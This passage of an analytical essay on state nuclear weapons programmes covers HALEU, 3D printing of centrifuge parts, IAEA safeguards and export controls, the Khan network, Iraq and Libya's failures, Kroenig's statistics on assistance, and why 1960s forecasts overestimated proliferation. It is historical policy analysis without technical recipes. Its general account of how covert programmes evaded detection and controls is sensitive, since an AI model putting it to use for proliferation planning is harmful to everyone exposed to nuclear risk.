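HALEU could give a state a head start on enrichment, whether or not it can be used directly in a weapon. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that even ordinary low-enriched fuel, obtained covertly, would let a state get more out of its enrichment plant. HALEU would provide a larger head start than that fuel. This risk is limited to states that have an enrichment plant or can build one, but by Kemp's account there are many of them.

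### What could 3D printing replace?

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. A state that could print the controlled parts of a centrifuge would have less need to buy them from abroad. A 2015 *Washington Post* headline predicted that people who could print guns at home would next print nuclear weapons.

Montgomery thinks this very unlikely. He writes that printing the fissile part of a weapon is "clearly out of reach for the present", though American national laboratories have had some success printing a uranium alloy. Printing some parts for the plants that produce fissile material is more plausible. The files would be easy to send and hard to control, and export controls did not cover the printers when he wrote.

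But printing takes experienced people, as conventional machining does. Large components are difficult to print, and engineers know less about the behavior of printed parts than of conventional ones. A state would also need special metal powders, some of which are already controlled, so its orders could still attract attention.

A 2017 study that Montgomery cites found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of proliferation. But metal printing has developed since then, and a secret programme that used it successfully would not disclose this. Printing makes some of the equipment easier to produce, but a programme would still need to obtain uranium. For now, the technology helps advanced manufacturers most, and Montgomery expects existing nuclear powers to gain more from it than new ones.

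### How detection adds to the barrier

Part of the difficulty of making fissile material has always been the risk that somebody will detect the plants. Hiding the work makes a programme more expensive, and a government may still lose its plants if a rival finds them. Inspectors, customs officers and satellite analysts therefore make weapons harder to build, even though they don't affect the physics.

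At declared plants, IAEA inspectors check the operator's records and physical inventories, and use seals, barriers and cameras to detect unrecorded movements. These methods work best for separate items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, and less well at enrichment and reprocessing plants, which handle material in bulk, because small measurement errors add up. In 1977 the IAEA had never safeguarded an enrichment plant, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought its proposed procedures for centrifuge plants left a serious gap. In 1993 the office was reassured that no country of particular concern had a large bulk-handling plant under comprehensive safeguards, but Iran later built one.

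Most members of the NPT may not handle nuclear material in any facility without safeguards, except for certain military uses such as submarine propulsion. An undeclared enrichment plant in one of these countries is therefore strong evidence of a weapons programme, even if nobody has yet enriched uranium to weapon grade. Equipment that could make chemical weapons is weaker evidence, because many factories have legitimate reasons to own it.

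Export controls force a state to choose between making a component itself and trying to buy it, which may reveal its weapons programme. These controls have usually become stricter after a failure. Iraq's secret programme had relied on dual-use goods, and its discovery in 1991 led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to extend its controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). In 1995 the suppliers began to require that non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities before receiving nuclear exports. They weakened that rule in 2008 by exempting India. Montgomery sees a general pattern in which each new route to a weapon provokes a reaction that closes much of it.

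Purchases are not always a reliable guide, though. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials took an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes as a sign of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets. In 1991, inspectors had found Iraqi enrichment equipment buried in the desert that Western intelligence had not known about. Both errors had large consequences, and a government planning a secret programme cannot know in advance whether its rivals will overestimate the programme or miss it.

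Academics can now follow construction month by month using satellite images, which were once available to only a few governments. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, found that work on a new centrifuge plant at Lanzhou began around October 2024 and had apparently ended by February 2026. He expected the plant to start operating as early as late 2026. A state company was building this large plant at a known site, so the case doesn't show whether an outsider would find a small, hidden one.

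Kangson in North Korea, which analysts believe is a covert enrichment plant, is a harder case. Montgomery says heat from the building probably helped them find it. He expects machine learning to help analysts search large collections of images and documents, but trials have given mixed results. One system used to scan news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks.

Centrifuges have made fissile material cheaper to produce and its production harder to detect. A diffusion plant like the wartime ones would be impossible to hide today, and a plutonium reactor is difficult to hide, although the Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1977 that a small plutonium programme might escape notice in a country that nobody suspected. A small centrifuge plant is harder to find than a diffusion plant or a large reactor, which is why Kemp's argument worries people who accept Montgomery's history.

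The evidence suggests that making fissile material is still the main barrier for a state, but for different reasons than in 1945. Many governments can afford it, and the basic technology is old. It is still difficult to assemble competent people, make many machines work together and finish before foreign governments notice and respond. A well-organised industrial state could probably do the technical part within a few years, so its main reasons to hesitate are the risk of discovery and how other states would respond. A badly organised state may fail at the technical part first, and its delays give other states more time to discover the programme.

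## Why have some state programmes failed or taken decades?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, even though centrifuges had made enrichment cheaper and ordinary workshops had improved. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) counts 17 programmes in which a government had clearly decided to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six other governments gave up. Iran's programme was unresolved when Hymans wrote, and Iran still had no weapon in 2026.

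The table compares the three later successes with two of the failures. The start dates and durations come from Hymans, and most of the information on foreign help comes from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance between states.

| State | Start | Years | Result | Main foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | First weapon in 1979; six built, all later dismantled | None on Kroenig's list |
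| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | First weapon in about 1990, tests in 1998 | Stolen European centrifuge plans; Chinese fissile material, enrichment technology and a weapon design |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Failed test in 2006, successful test in 2009 | Pakistani enrichment technology |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | No weapon; ended after the 1991 Gulf War | Italian help with reprocessing; foreign suppliers of equipment |
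| Libya | 1970 | 33 | No weapon; abandoned in 2003 | Pakistani enrichment equipment and a weapon design |

Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide what they do. Another widely used dataset dates the start of South Africa's programme to 1971, which would make it eight years long. Counting North Korea's 2006 test as a success would shorten its programme to 26 years. Neither change would alter the overall pattern.

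The 17-year average is misleading because it combines programmes of 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than the average state that started before 1970. The success rate also combines governments that could not build a bomb with governments that stopped wanting one. Montgomery, for instance, attributes Brazil's limited effort to the lack of a clear motive for going further. The figures therefore show that decades of technical progress were not enough to make success quick or likely, but they don't show that the task became harder.

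### How small can a successful programme be?

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. South African officials put the programme's cost at about 700 to 800 million rand, or roughly $220 million to $250 million at that month's exchange rate. The real cost in dollars was higher, because the rand had been worth considerably more when the government spent most of the money. At its largest, the weapons work employed a few hundred people, not counting the enrichment plant's staff, compared with more than 1,000 for Britain's weapons work.

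South Africa had several advantages. It mined its own uranium, had an industrial economy, and did not join the NPT until 1991, so it had no treaty obligation to open its enrichment plant to inspectors. It also wanted only a few weapons and, as Mackenzie and Spinardi noted, was willing to take some shortcuts in designing them. The government never announced a nuclear test, so outsiders can't know how reliably the weapons would have worked.

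The South African programme therefore supports the Office of Technology Assessment's minimum cost estimate of about $200 million. A state with its own uranium, competent engineers and modest aims could build a small arsenal for a few hundred million dollars. Few of the states that have tried since had all three advantages.

### What did Iraq and Libya get for their money?

Iraq spent roughly $1 billion over nearly a decade, according to Hymans (2013), *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote of many billions. Even the lower figure is five times the office's minimum and ten times the hundred million dollars that George Tenet, a former CIA director quoted by Hymans, said would be enough for anyone to become a nuclear power. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called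 the programme "a spectacular failure" and probably one of the most expensive industrial undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced.

After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered Iraq's scientists to build a weapon, and they responded enthusiastically. According to Hymans, the leadership then wore down their enthusiasm through years of distrustful and divisive treatment, and the programme came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. Kroenig lists several enrichment methods that Iraq tried without success before it settled on one.

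After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq launched a crash programme to build a single bomb within months, using a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as reactor fuel. The programme made almost no progress, even though Iraq already had this material and had spent years working on other parts of the problem. But the programme had only a few months before the war began, so it does not show how long Iraq would have needed in peacetime.

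Experts still disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA concluded that Iraq might have had a bomb made with its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Officials in Washington thought this was far too complacent, but Hymans thinks the IAEA overstated what Iraq could do. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes for her book *Unclear Physics*. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she writes that Iraq came "dangerously close to a major breakthrough".

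Part of this dispute is about what Iraq would have done without the war, which nobody can know. Hymans objects to the question because Saddam chose to invade Kuwait before his scientists had finished. During the war, the regime also made its leading nuclear staff stay inside their facilities as human shields. A ruler who treated the programme this way in 1991 might not have supported it for another five years.

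Libya failed more completely. It bought weapon blueprints and the equipment for an industrial-scale enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan's network. When IAEA inspectors came to remove the equipment after Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, much of it was still in packing crates. A commission that reported to the US president on intelligence failures concluded that a state able to buy the parts may still be unable to put them together.

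Libya had trouble getting its staff to come to work. Braut-Hegghammer found that some stayed away because of the commute and others because they had taken second jobs to add to their low pay. Laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be growing. Libya also depended on foreign staff, and during its brief war with Egypt in 1977, the Egyptians among them effectively went on strike for better conditions.

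National wealth doesn't explain which states succeeded. Hymans calculates that the states that built a bomb had an average income per person of $3,773 when they started, in 1990 prices, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. Oil may account for some of this difference, since it can raise a country's income without giving it experienced engineers or factories.

### The Khan network

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan, where he ran a large part of the enrichment programme. According to Kroenig, the later transfers from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea took place between 1987 and 2002. The usual account is that Khan's network made it much easier to start a nuclear weapons programme, and some writers called it a "nuclear Wal-Mart".

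Montgomery examines Khan's network because, if plans and parts ever speed up a nuclear programme, they should have done so for its recipients. He concludes that they mostly slowed the recipients down. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the designers' reasons for their choices, which were part of the designers' tacit knowledge. When Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine for this one, its engineers had to change all their plans for enrichment.

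Pakistan's industry was not ready to make the more complicated machine, so the programme needed suppliers abroad. The government added to the difficulties by letting its plutonium and uranium programmes compete with each other and by barely supervising Khan.

Khan's customers had less experience than Pakistan, and some of the parts they received were used or broken. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was a poor design, but it could not test a new design until 2009.

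Buying from the network also made the buyers easier to detect. Its customers used the same kinds of parts, so what investigators learned about one programme helped them recognise the others. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, stopped on its way to Libya. Discovering the network revealed parts of the Iranian, Libyan and Pakistani programmes. According to Montgomery, knowledge of the centrifuges also helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

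Montgomery's evidence of delay is strong in the case of Pakistan, whose stolen design took far longer than the simple centrifuges in Kemp's study. The evidence that Khan's network slowed Libya is weaker, because Libya had achieved very little in the decades before it bought his equipment. The purchase did not help Libya and later made its programme easier to find.

Iran is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument. It lost years to its poor first centrifuge, but went on to build an enrichment industry large enough for the United States and Israel to go to war over. Kroenig attributes much of Iran's progress to Pakistani help. Nobody can say whether the network delayed Iran or gave it a start it could not otherwise have had, because nobody knows whether Iran would have developed a simple centrifuge by itself.

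### Kroenig's case that assistance works

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, agrees that tacit knowledge matters but argues that a more advanced state can supply it along with the plans. Such help can also save the recipient money and let it advance undetected until other governments have few options left to stop it.

His clearest example is Israel. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. China gave Pakistan similar help in the 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed at the enrichment plant until it was working. Since Pakistan had much better help than Khan's stolen plans, its eventual success is weak evidence of their value.

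To test the argument more widely, Kroenig collected data on 156 countries for the years 1945 to 2000. He counted assistance as "sensitive" if a state received weapons-grade material, help with designing or building a weapon, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with research or power reactors did not count. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, and a quarter of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired weapons by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 countries, or about 4 per cent.

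This simple comparison could mislead, because suppliers may choose to help states that are already rich or threatened by a rival. Kroenig therefore estimated a state's yearly risk of acquiring weapons with a model that held constant factors such as income, industry, rivalries and alliances. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times its level without assistance. When he compared each recipient with similar states that had received no help, the estimate rose to roughly thirteen times.

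These estimates include many states that had no interest in a bomb. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, assistance raised the risk by 338 per cent, to a little over four times the risk without it. This comparison is more useful for judging whether help makes a programme more likely to succeed, but it is less certain. Kroenig's standard error is compatible with anything from a very small effect to a seventeenfold increase.

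The result also depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if one leaves out China, Israel or Pakistan, but not if one leaves out any two of them. Kroenig points out that this is unsurprising, since only one recipient that acquired weapons then remains. But the statistics therefore add little to the histories of those three countries. His coding also requires some difficult judgements. He describes Egypt as a state that failed to get substantial help, although his own list includes French assistance to Egypt with reprocessing.

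In his model, a state's own industry matters even more. States that produced steel and had a large electricity supply were about thirty times as likely to acquire weapons in a given year as similar states below that threshold. Foreign help with building reactors did not raise the risk and may have lowered it. Kroenig suggests that some governments accept civil nuclear help in return for giving up weapons, which is the bargain the NPT offers.

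Kroenig and Montgomery disagree less than they appear to. Kroenig measures whether a state eventually acquired weapons, while Montgomery asks how quickly it did so and how much secrecy it lost. They also rely on cases involving different kinds of help. France, China and the Soviet Union trained people or sent their own specialists along with the equipment. Libya received equipment and documents that its staff could not use. Kroenig groups these transfers together, so his estimate can't show which part of the help mattered.

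The buyer's ability also matters. Montgomery observes that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. Hymans finds that foreign help can greatly speed up a well-run programme but may set back a badly run one. Both would expect Chinese specialists to achieve more in Pakistan than crates of equipment could in Libya.

A supplier's motives affect how much help it gives. According to the summary of a Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion with Kroenig and David Albright, who has studied illicit nuclear trade, states are particularly worrying suppliers because they have expertise and can undermine export controls. A government that wants its client to succeed also has more reason to keep helping until the plant works than a dealer who is paid for the delivery. The Khan network is hard to classify as either kind of supplier. Kroenig considers its sales state-sponsored because senior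 Pakistani officials, including heads of state, supported them, while Montgomery stresses how little anyone supervised Khan.

### Why do some governments manage the work badly?

Hymans looked for an explanation in how rulers treat their scientists, after first considering other causes. Nearly all the states that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor, so ignorance of nuclear technology could not explain why they were slower. He also found no sign that the choice between uranium and plutonium made much difference.

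Inspections and export controls are a more plausible cause of the slowdown, and Hymans acknowledged these efforts in an interview for *The Diplomat* (Keck, 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). But he argued that the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, while these efforts remained weak until the early 1990s, when inspectors discovered how much they had missed in Iraq.

Hymans's own explanation is professional autonomy. He argues from case studies of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina that scientists and engineers work best when they control their own work and can base decisions on technical evidence. He borrows terms from the sociologist Max Weber to contrast "legal-rational" states, whose institutions deter leaders from interfering in technical matters, with "neopatrimonial" states, where one man rules through personal loyalty. Neopatrimonial rulers can interfere easily, and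 the more they want a bomb, the more they tend to do so.

Argentina's president Juan Perón chose the wrong expert to lead a secret project to produce controlled fusion energy. After World War II he put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge. Richter claimed success after a few years, and Perón announced it to the world before it became clear that Richter had misread his experiment. Argentina's established physicists could have warned Perón, but he had lost their support. Argentina was not building a bomb, but a government that hires foreign experts for a weapons programme must also judge whether they are competent.

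In Yugoslavia, President Tito sent young scientists to leading Western laboratories and later ordered a bomb. The training gave them the knowledge to help with a weapon, but it also led to better careers abroad, and many stayed there, including several important members of his original nuclear team. Some of those who worked for Yugoslavia tried to restrain its military ambitions.

China appears to be the exception, because it was poor and Mao Zedong dominated its politics, yet it tested a bomb three years ahead of its original target. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise above political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts. The timing was also fortunate. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution two years after the test, and many scientists ended up working on farms. China's nuclear submarine project, still unfinished at that point, suffered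 badly.

A contributor to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum on international security research, found the emphasis on management convincing. But historians usually judge how well a programme was managed after they know how it ended. The theory is also hard to refute, because Hymans expects neopatrimonial states to take longer and fail more often but does not say they cannot succeed. Pakistan, which took 18 years, and Libya, which failed, would both fit the theory.

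Braut-Hegghammer disputes part of this account. Using documents and interviews with scientists, officials and others, she found that Saddam and Gaddafi did not closely control their nuclear programmes. They had weakened their state institutions to keep power, and so could not supervise complicated technical work. Iraqi managers hid serious failures and delays from Saddam. He realised they weren't telling him everything but had no organisation capable of checking. His scientists also kept working on their preferred technologies even when these produced no results.

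Braut-Hegghammer argues that Libya did much worse than Iraq partly because of how each ruler weakened the state. Saddam split up Iraq's institutions, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's in an attempt to create a "stateless state". Iraq could still assemble a large technical workforce, but Libya had trouble staffing its laboratories.

Her findings suggest that autonomy alone would not have saved these programmes. The Iraqi scientists who hid failures had considerable freedom in practice and used some of it to continue with methods that did not work. Engineers need enough freedom to report bad news, and they need managers who can understand it and act on it. Neither Hymans nor Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq had both.

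Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks study what kind of government starts a nuclear weapons programme in the first place. Their 2012 paper *Making it Personal*, a draft of an article they published in 2014, measures how far one person dominates a regime. Their index for the years up to 1999 combines the answers to eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether access to high office depends on his favour. They call regimes that score highly "personalist" and compare them with all other regimes between 1946 and 2009.

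Personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons more often than other regimes. They did so in 5.4 per cent of their years in power, against 2.7 per cent for other regimes, on one list of programmes, and in 7 per cent against 2.1 per cent on another. Some of that gap could exist because badly run programmes last longer and so count for more years. Way and Weeks therefore estimated the chance of starting a programme as well, and found it about two and a half times as high under personalist rule. This estimate is less certain because it is based on only 15 to 17 programme starts, depending on the list.

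They think such rulers have more to gain from a bomb and fewer people to stop them. A strong army could protect a dictator from foreign attack but might also overthrow him, while a nuclear weapon protects him and is controlled by scientists.

Personal rule does not make failure certain. Way and Weeks classify Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, and both got the bomb fairly quickly. Stalin had a highly developed bureaucracy, which is why Way and Weeks distinguish personalist from neopatrimonial government. A dictator who can give orders to competent institutions may support a nuclear programme very effectively.

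Together, these studies suggest why the success rate fell even as the technology became easier. Since 1970, many of the governments most capable of building a bomb have not tried, and several that did try were poorly equipped to manage the work. If this explanation is right, Iraq and Libya are a poor guide to how long a well-organised industrial state would take.

### Four stages, and North Korea

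Montgomery combines the technical, political and international explanations by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. New users gain access to the technology (diffusion), put it into production or wide use (adoption), and change their existing organisations and plants to incorporate it (integration). Other states try to contain the technology or undo its spread (stabilisation).

Different things can go wrong at each stage. Export controls may keep a technology from spreading. A state with access to it may lack the skills or industry to adopt it. A state that gets it working may not integrate it because of rivalry between departments, dependence on foreign suppliers or fading interest. Other governments may respond with inspections, sabotage or an agreement to give the programme up. Libya received the technology but hardly adopted it. Pakistan adopted it slowly and had to reorganise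 its enrichment programme around a design it had not developed.

North Korea was poor, isolated and under the personal rule of the Kim family, so it should have struggled at least as much as Pakistan, but Montgomery finds that it made better choices than Iran and Libya. It picked the better of the centrifuge designs that Pakistan could offer and moved quickly to make the parts at home, which reduced its dependence on suppliers. Its first test used plutonium, so enrichment mattered mainly for the size of its later arsenal.

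Other governments failed to contain North Korea's programme. The country's orders for centrifuge materials had given the United States important intelligence, and Montgomery thinks that better handling of it could have constrained the programme.

Montgomery's framework can describe this history, but it would not have predicted it. He lists more than a dozen things that can limit the spread of a technology, but does not say how much each one matters. North Korea had several of the weaknesses on the list and still succeeded. Montgomery has to explain that by pointing to good decisions, which are hard to foresee. The stages are more useful for showing that buying equipment is only the beginning than for forecasting which programmes will fail.

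Persistence may be the more important difference. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam and Gaddafi both let wars and threats to their own rule take precedence over nuclear weapons. North Korea kept paying for its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved. Way and Weeks cite an estimate by the nuclear disarmament group Global Zero that the country was later spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, or nearly 2 per cent of its economy.

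Even so, North Korea's first test, in 2006, failed by Hymans's account. That ended the run of apparently successful first tests that MacKenzie and Spinardi had noted in 1995. North Korea tested again in 2009, with what Hymans calls minimal success, and again in 2013. The failed test brought international sanctions, but the government survived them and could use what its engineers had learned.

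## Why are there far fewer nuclear-armed states than forecast?

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than President Kennedy feared. According to the transcript in HistoryCentral's *Press Conference March 21, 1963* (1963), he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might have to face 25. By 1975 there were six, plus India, which had tested a device the year before. North Korea, the ninth of today's nuclear-armed states, held its first test more than forty years after Kennedy's warning.

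Kennedy was arguing for the treaty and said this would happen "unless we are successful", so he was giving a warning more than a forecast. But Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's numbers to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had sent him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected that many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was then.

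### Did the forecasters misjudge capability or intention?

American intelligence agencies had been studying the question since 1957. They called it the "fourth country problem" until France became the fourth nuclear-armed country in 1960, and then the "Nth country problem". The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) shows how their views changed. In 1957 analysts were nearly certain that more and more countries would get the bomb within a decade, and they gave Japan an even chance. By June 1963, three months after Kennedy's press conference, they wrote that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years.

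The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) found that eight countries besides France could build nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within a decade. But the analysts believed that only China had started, and they expected politics and military strategy to matter more than differences in wealth and technical skill in determining which countries built them.

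The table puts the CIA's estimates of how quickly these countries could test a device next to McNamara's ratings of how much they wanted one, as Lavoy reproduces them.

| Country | Time from decision to first test (CIA) | Motivation (McNamara) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | No weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | First weapon in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | No weapon |
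| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Test in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | No weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | High | Test in 1964 |

McNamara's ratings of motivation predicted which countries would build nuclear weapons better than the CIA's estimates of capability did. Canada could have had the bomb first but never built one. China and Israel, which had the highest motivation of the eight countries in McNamara's forecast for 1973, both built one. India's motivation rose after China's test. The forecast went wrong mainly because it included states, such as Australia and Japan, whose motivation McNamara himself had rated as low.

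Technical capability still mattered. McNamara rated Egypt's motivation as moderate to high, the same as Israel's, but thought Egypt would need more than ten years to test a device, and it never built one. However, Pakistan and North Korea, which do not appear in his table, both eventually built weapons from a much weaker industrial base than Canada's or Italy's.

The estimates of capability are also less reliable than they look, because nobody can check how long Canada or Sweden would have taken. In China's case the analysts were right partly by luck. They thought a test was most likely in late 1964 or later, because they believed a small reactor was producing plutonium. China did test a bomb in October 1964, but it used enriched uranium. In 1966 the agencies thought South Africa would need substantial outside help, and Lavoy points out that they underestimated South Africa.

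Intentions were even harder to see, since governments hide them. The National Security Archive notes that in 1957 the analysts did not know that France had already made its basic decisions on a nuclear capability. They may also not have known that Australia wanted reactors partly to keep the option of building weapons. According to Lavoy, India had been secretly working towards a bomb for more than a decade before the 1966 estimate. The analysts missed some interest in nuclear weapons, but the bigger mistake in the most pessimistic forecasts was the assumption that most states able to build the bomb would do so.

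### How analysts measure latency

A state's nuclear latency, its technical ability to build a weapon, is easier to measure than its intention. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61, September 21* (1961) was an early attempt to measure latency. It rated 14 countries on their uranium, nuclear research, nuclear power and industry, with up to three marks for each. Adding up the marks gives France 12, Canada 11 and Sweden 9. Israel gets 3, the same as Switzerland and the Netherlands and ahead of only Egypt. Six years later Israel had a weapon, thanks to French help and a strong motive, neither of which the ratings measured.

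Modern researchers usually count the plants that can produce fissile material. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which aims to list every known enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012. Its 253 entries record each plant's type and size and whether its status is ambiguous. Roughly thirty countries have had at least one plant. Ten of them, counting South Africa, built nuclear weapons, so about two thirds of the countries that had a plant never built a weapon.

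This measure overstates some states' capability because it includes laboratory facilities as well as industrial plants. One entry is a set of shielded laboratory cells in Algeria, which left that country far less capable than Japan. A list of plants also leaves out the tacit knowledge of the people who run them. Some researchers therefore combine many indicators in a statistical model to estimate a state's overall nuclear proficiency.

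Statistical studies find that technical capacity matters. Kroenig, for example, found that industrial states were more likely than others to acquire nuclear weapons. But so few states have acquired them that even a state with far better odds than most was unlikely to build a bomb in any given year. Technical capacity is therefore a better guide to which states probably can't build a bomb soon than to which ones will.

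The link between enrichment plants and weapons is also hard to interpret, because some governments build the plants to have the option of a bomb, so the plants are partly a sign of existing interest. The type of government matters too. Way and Weeks found that governments under personalist rulers were more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, which a measure of technology alone would miss.

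### Japan and Sweden

Japan has more of the technology needed for a nuclear weapon than almost any other state without one. It has built an enrichment plant and reprocessing plants, and owns tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Its nuclear plants are under IAEA safeguards. Most experts assume it could build a weapon fairly quickly if it decided to, although nobody has tested this.

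In 1961 American analysts thought that Japan might want a bomb if it lost confidence in American protection or if China tested one. China tested a bomb three years later, and North Korea has since done so too, but Japan still has no nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* shows that by 1964 the American intelligence agencies thought the odds were against a Japanese bomb, partly because of political opposition in Japan. Japan has also kept its alliance with the United States, so its history can't show whether that opposition or the alliance mattered more.

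Sweden is a useful comparison because it had no formal alliance until it joined NATO in 2024. Its armed forces were strongly interested in nuclear weapons and ran a secret research programme in the 1950s and 1960s. The 1961 estimate listed Sweden and India as the countries that might start a programme in time to have usable weapons within ten years. According to the estimate, if Sweden decided in 1963 to go ahead, it could test a device by 1965 or 1966 and have nuclear-armed missiles by the end of the decade.

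American officials who knew Sweden disagreed about its nuclear potential. In 1958 the economics counsellor at the embassy in Stockholm thought the intelligence agencies exaggerated it, while the army attaché mostly agreed with the agencies. Meanwhile, Swedish public opinion was turning against nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and gave up the option of building them. It may have expected NATO to help it in a war with the Soviet Union, although it had no promise of this.

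### Why did capable states hold back?

American protection is a plausible reason why some allies did not build nuclear weapons. In 1963 the CIA thought that West German interest in a national bomb would grow if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Some smaller allies also hoped to get nuclear weapons more cheaply from a friendly power if they ever needed them. Kennedy proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force, partly to satisfy such demand in Europe. The force never materialized, and West Germany still did not build a bomb.

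But Britain and France built their own weapons while allied to the United States. The CIA thought that France wanted above all to raise its prestige and to lead a Europe less dependent on Washington, and an American promise of protection could not satisfy either aim. An alliance does more to reduce the need for a bomb when a government mainly wants protection than when it wants status or independence.

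*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) gives the NPT much of the credit, saying that a robust non-proliferation regime has contained the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states. In 1963, the CIA predicted some of the effects of such a treaty. It expected China to refuse to sign and doubted that France or Israel would; China and France did not join until 1992, and Israel never has. But the CIA thought the treaty would still inhibit other states that stayed outside it and strengthen existing opponents of the bomb.

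The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain why Canada, Italy and Japan had not started weapons programmes before it opened for signature in 1968. It probably made their restraint more durable, because a later government that wanted a weapon would have to break a promise and evade inspectors. It also assured each member that its neighbours were making the same promise. It was less effective with governments that joined and pursued a weapon anyway, as Iraq, Libya and North Korea did.

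The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, which a group of advisers wrote for President Johnson, expressed optimism that a major American effort could slow or stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the advisers thought other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. Most other countries still abstained, although the arms race continued for another two decades.

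The threat of attack played little part in these early decisions. In 1963 and 1964, the United States considered bombing China's nuclear plants. According to Lavoy, officials discussed a joint strike with the Soviet Union, which Moscow rejected, and a covert one that might have involved the Chinese nationalists. They gave up the idea because they knew too little about China's programme, feared a wider war, and did not think a small Chinese arsenal justified the risk.

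Sanctions and attacks have mattered more since then for governments hostile to the United States or Israel. Their effect is hard to measure because the threat works best when a government never starts a programme, which leaves no evidence. An attack can also strengthen a government's effort to build a weapon, as the Israeli air strike of 1981 did in Iraq.

The most general explanation is that most governments did not want the bomb enough. In 1985, American intelligence analysts reviewed earlier forecasts and concluded that governments in developing countries had weaker incentives to build weapons than the agencies had once thought. Over the previous decade, most changes had increased the drawbacks of a weapon and reduced the expected gains.

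A small arsenal would have been of little use to several industrial countries. The 1961 analysts noted that Israel's targets were close by and poorly defended, so a few bombs and some ordinary aircraft could give it a significant capability. Most European countries and Canada would have needed advanced, long-range missiles or bombers to threaten the Soviet Union, which made a useful arsenal far more expensive. In 1963 the CIA put the cost of a minimal programme at $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and France's spending so far at $2.5 billion, at least two thirds of it related to military programmes. So Sweden may have been two or three years from a test but still a long way from a weapon that would have made it safer.

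These explanations overlap, since alliances, treaties and threats of attack all work by changing what a government expects to gain from a bomb. Rostow (1964) made this point in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, when he was head of policy planning at the State Department. He called the decision a "complex politico-military calculus" and argued that the United States should work on the specific factors that counted in each capital. The cases support him. An alliance helps to explain why Japan has no bomb but not why Sweden has none, and domestic opposition mattered in both countries. The governments that built weapons despite sanctions had unusually strong reasons to want them.

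### Iran

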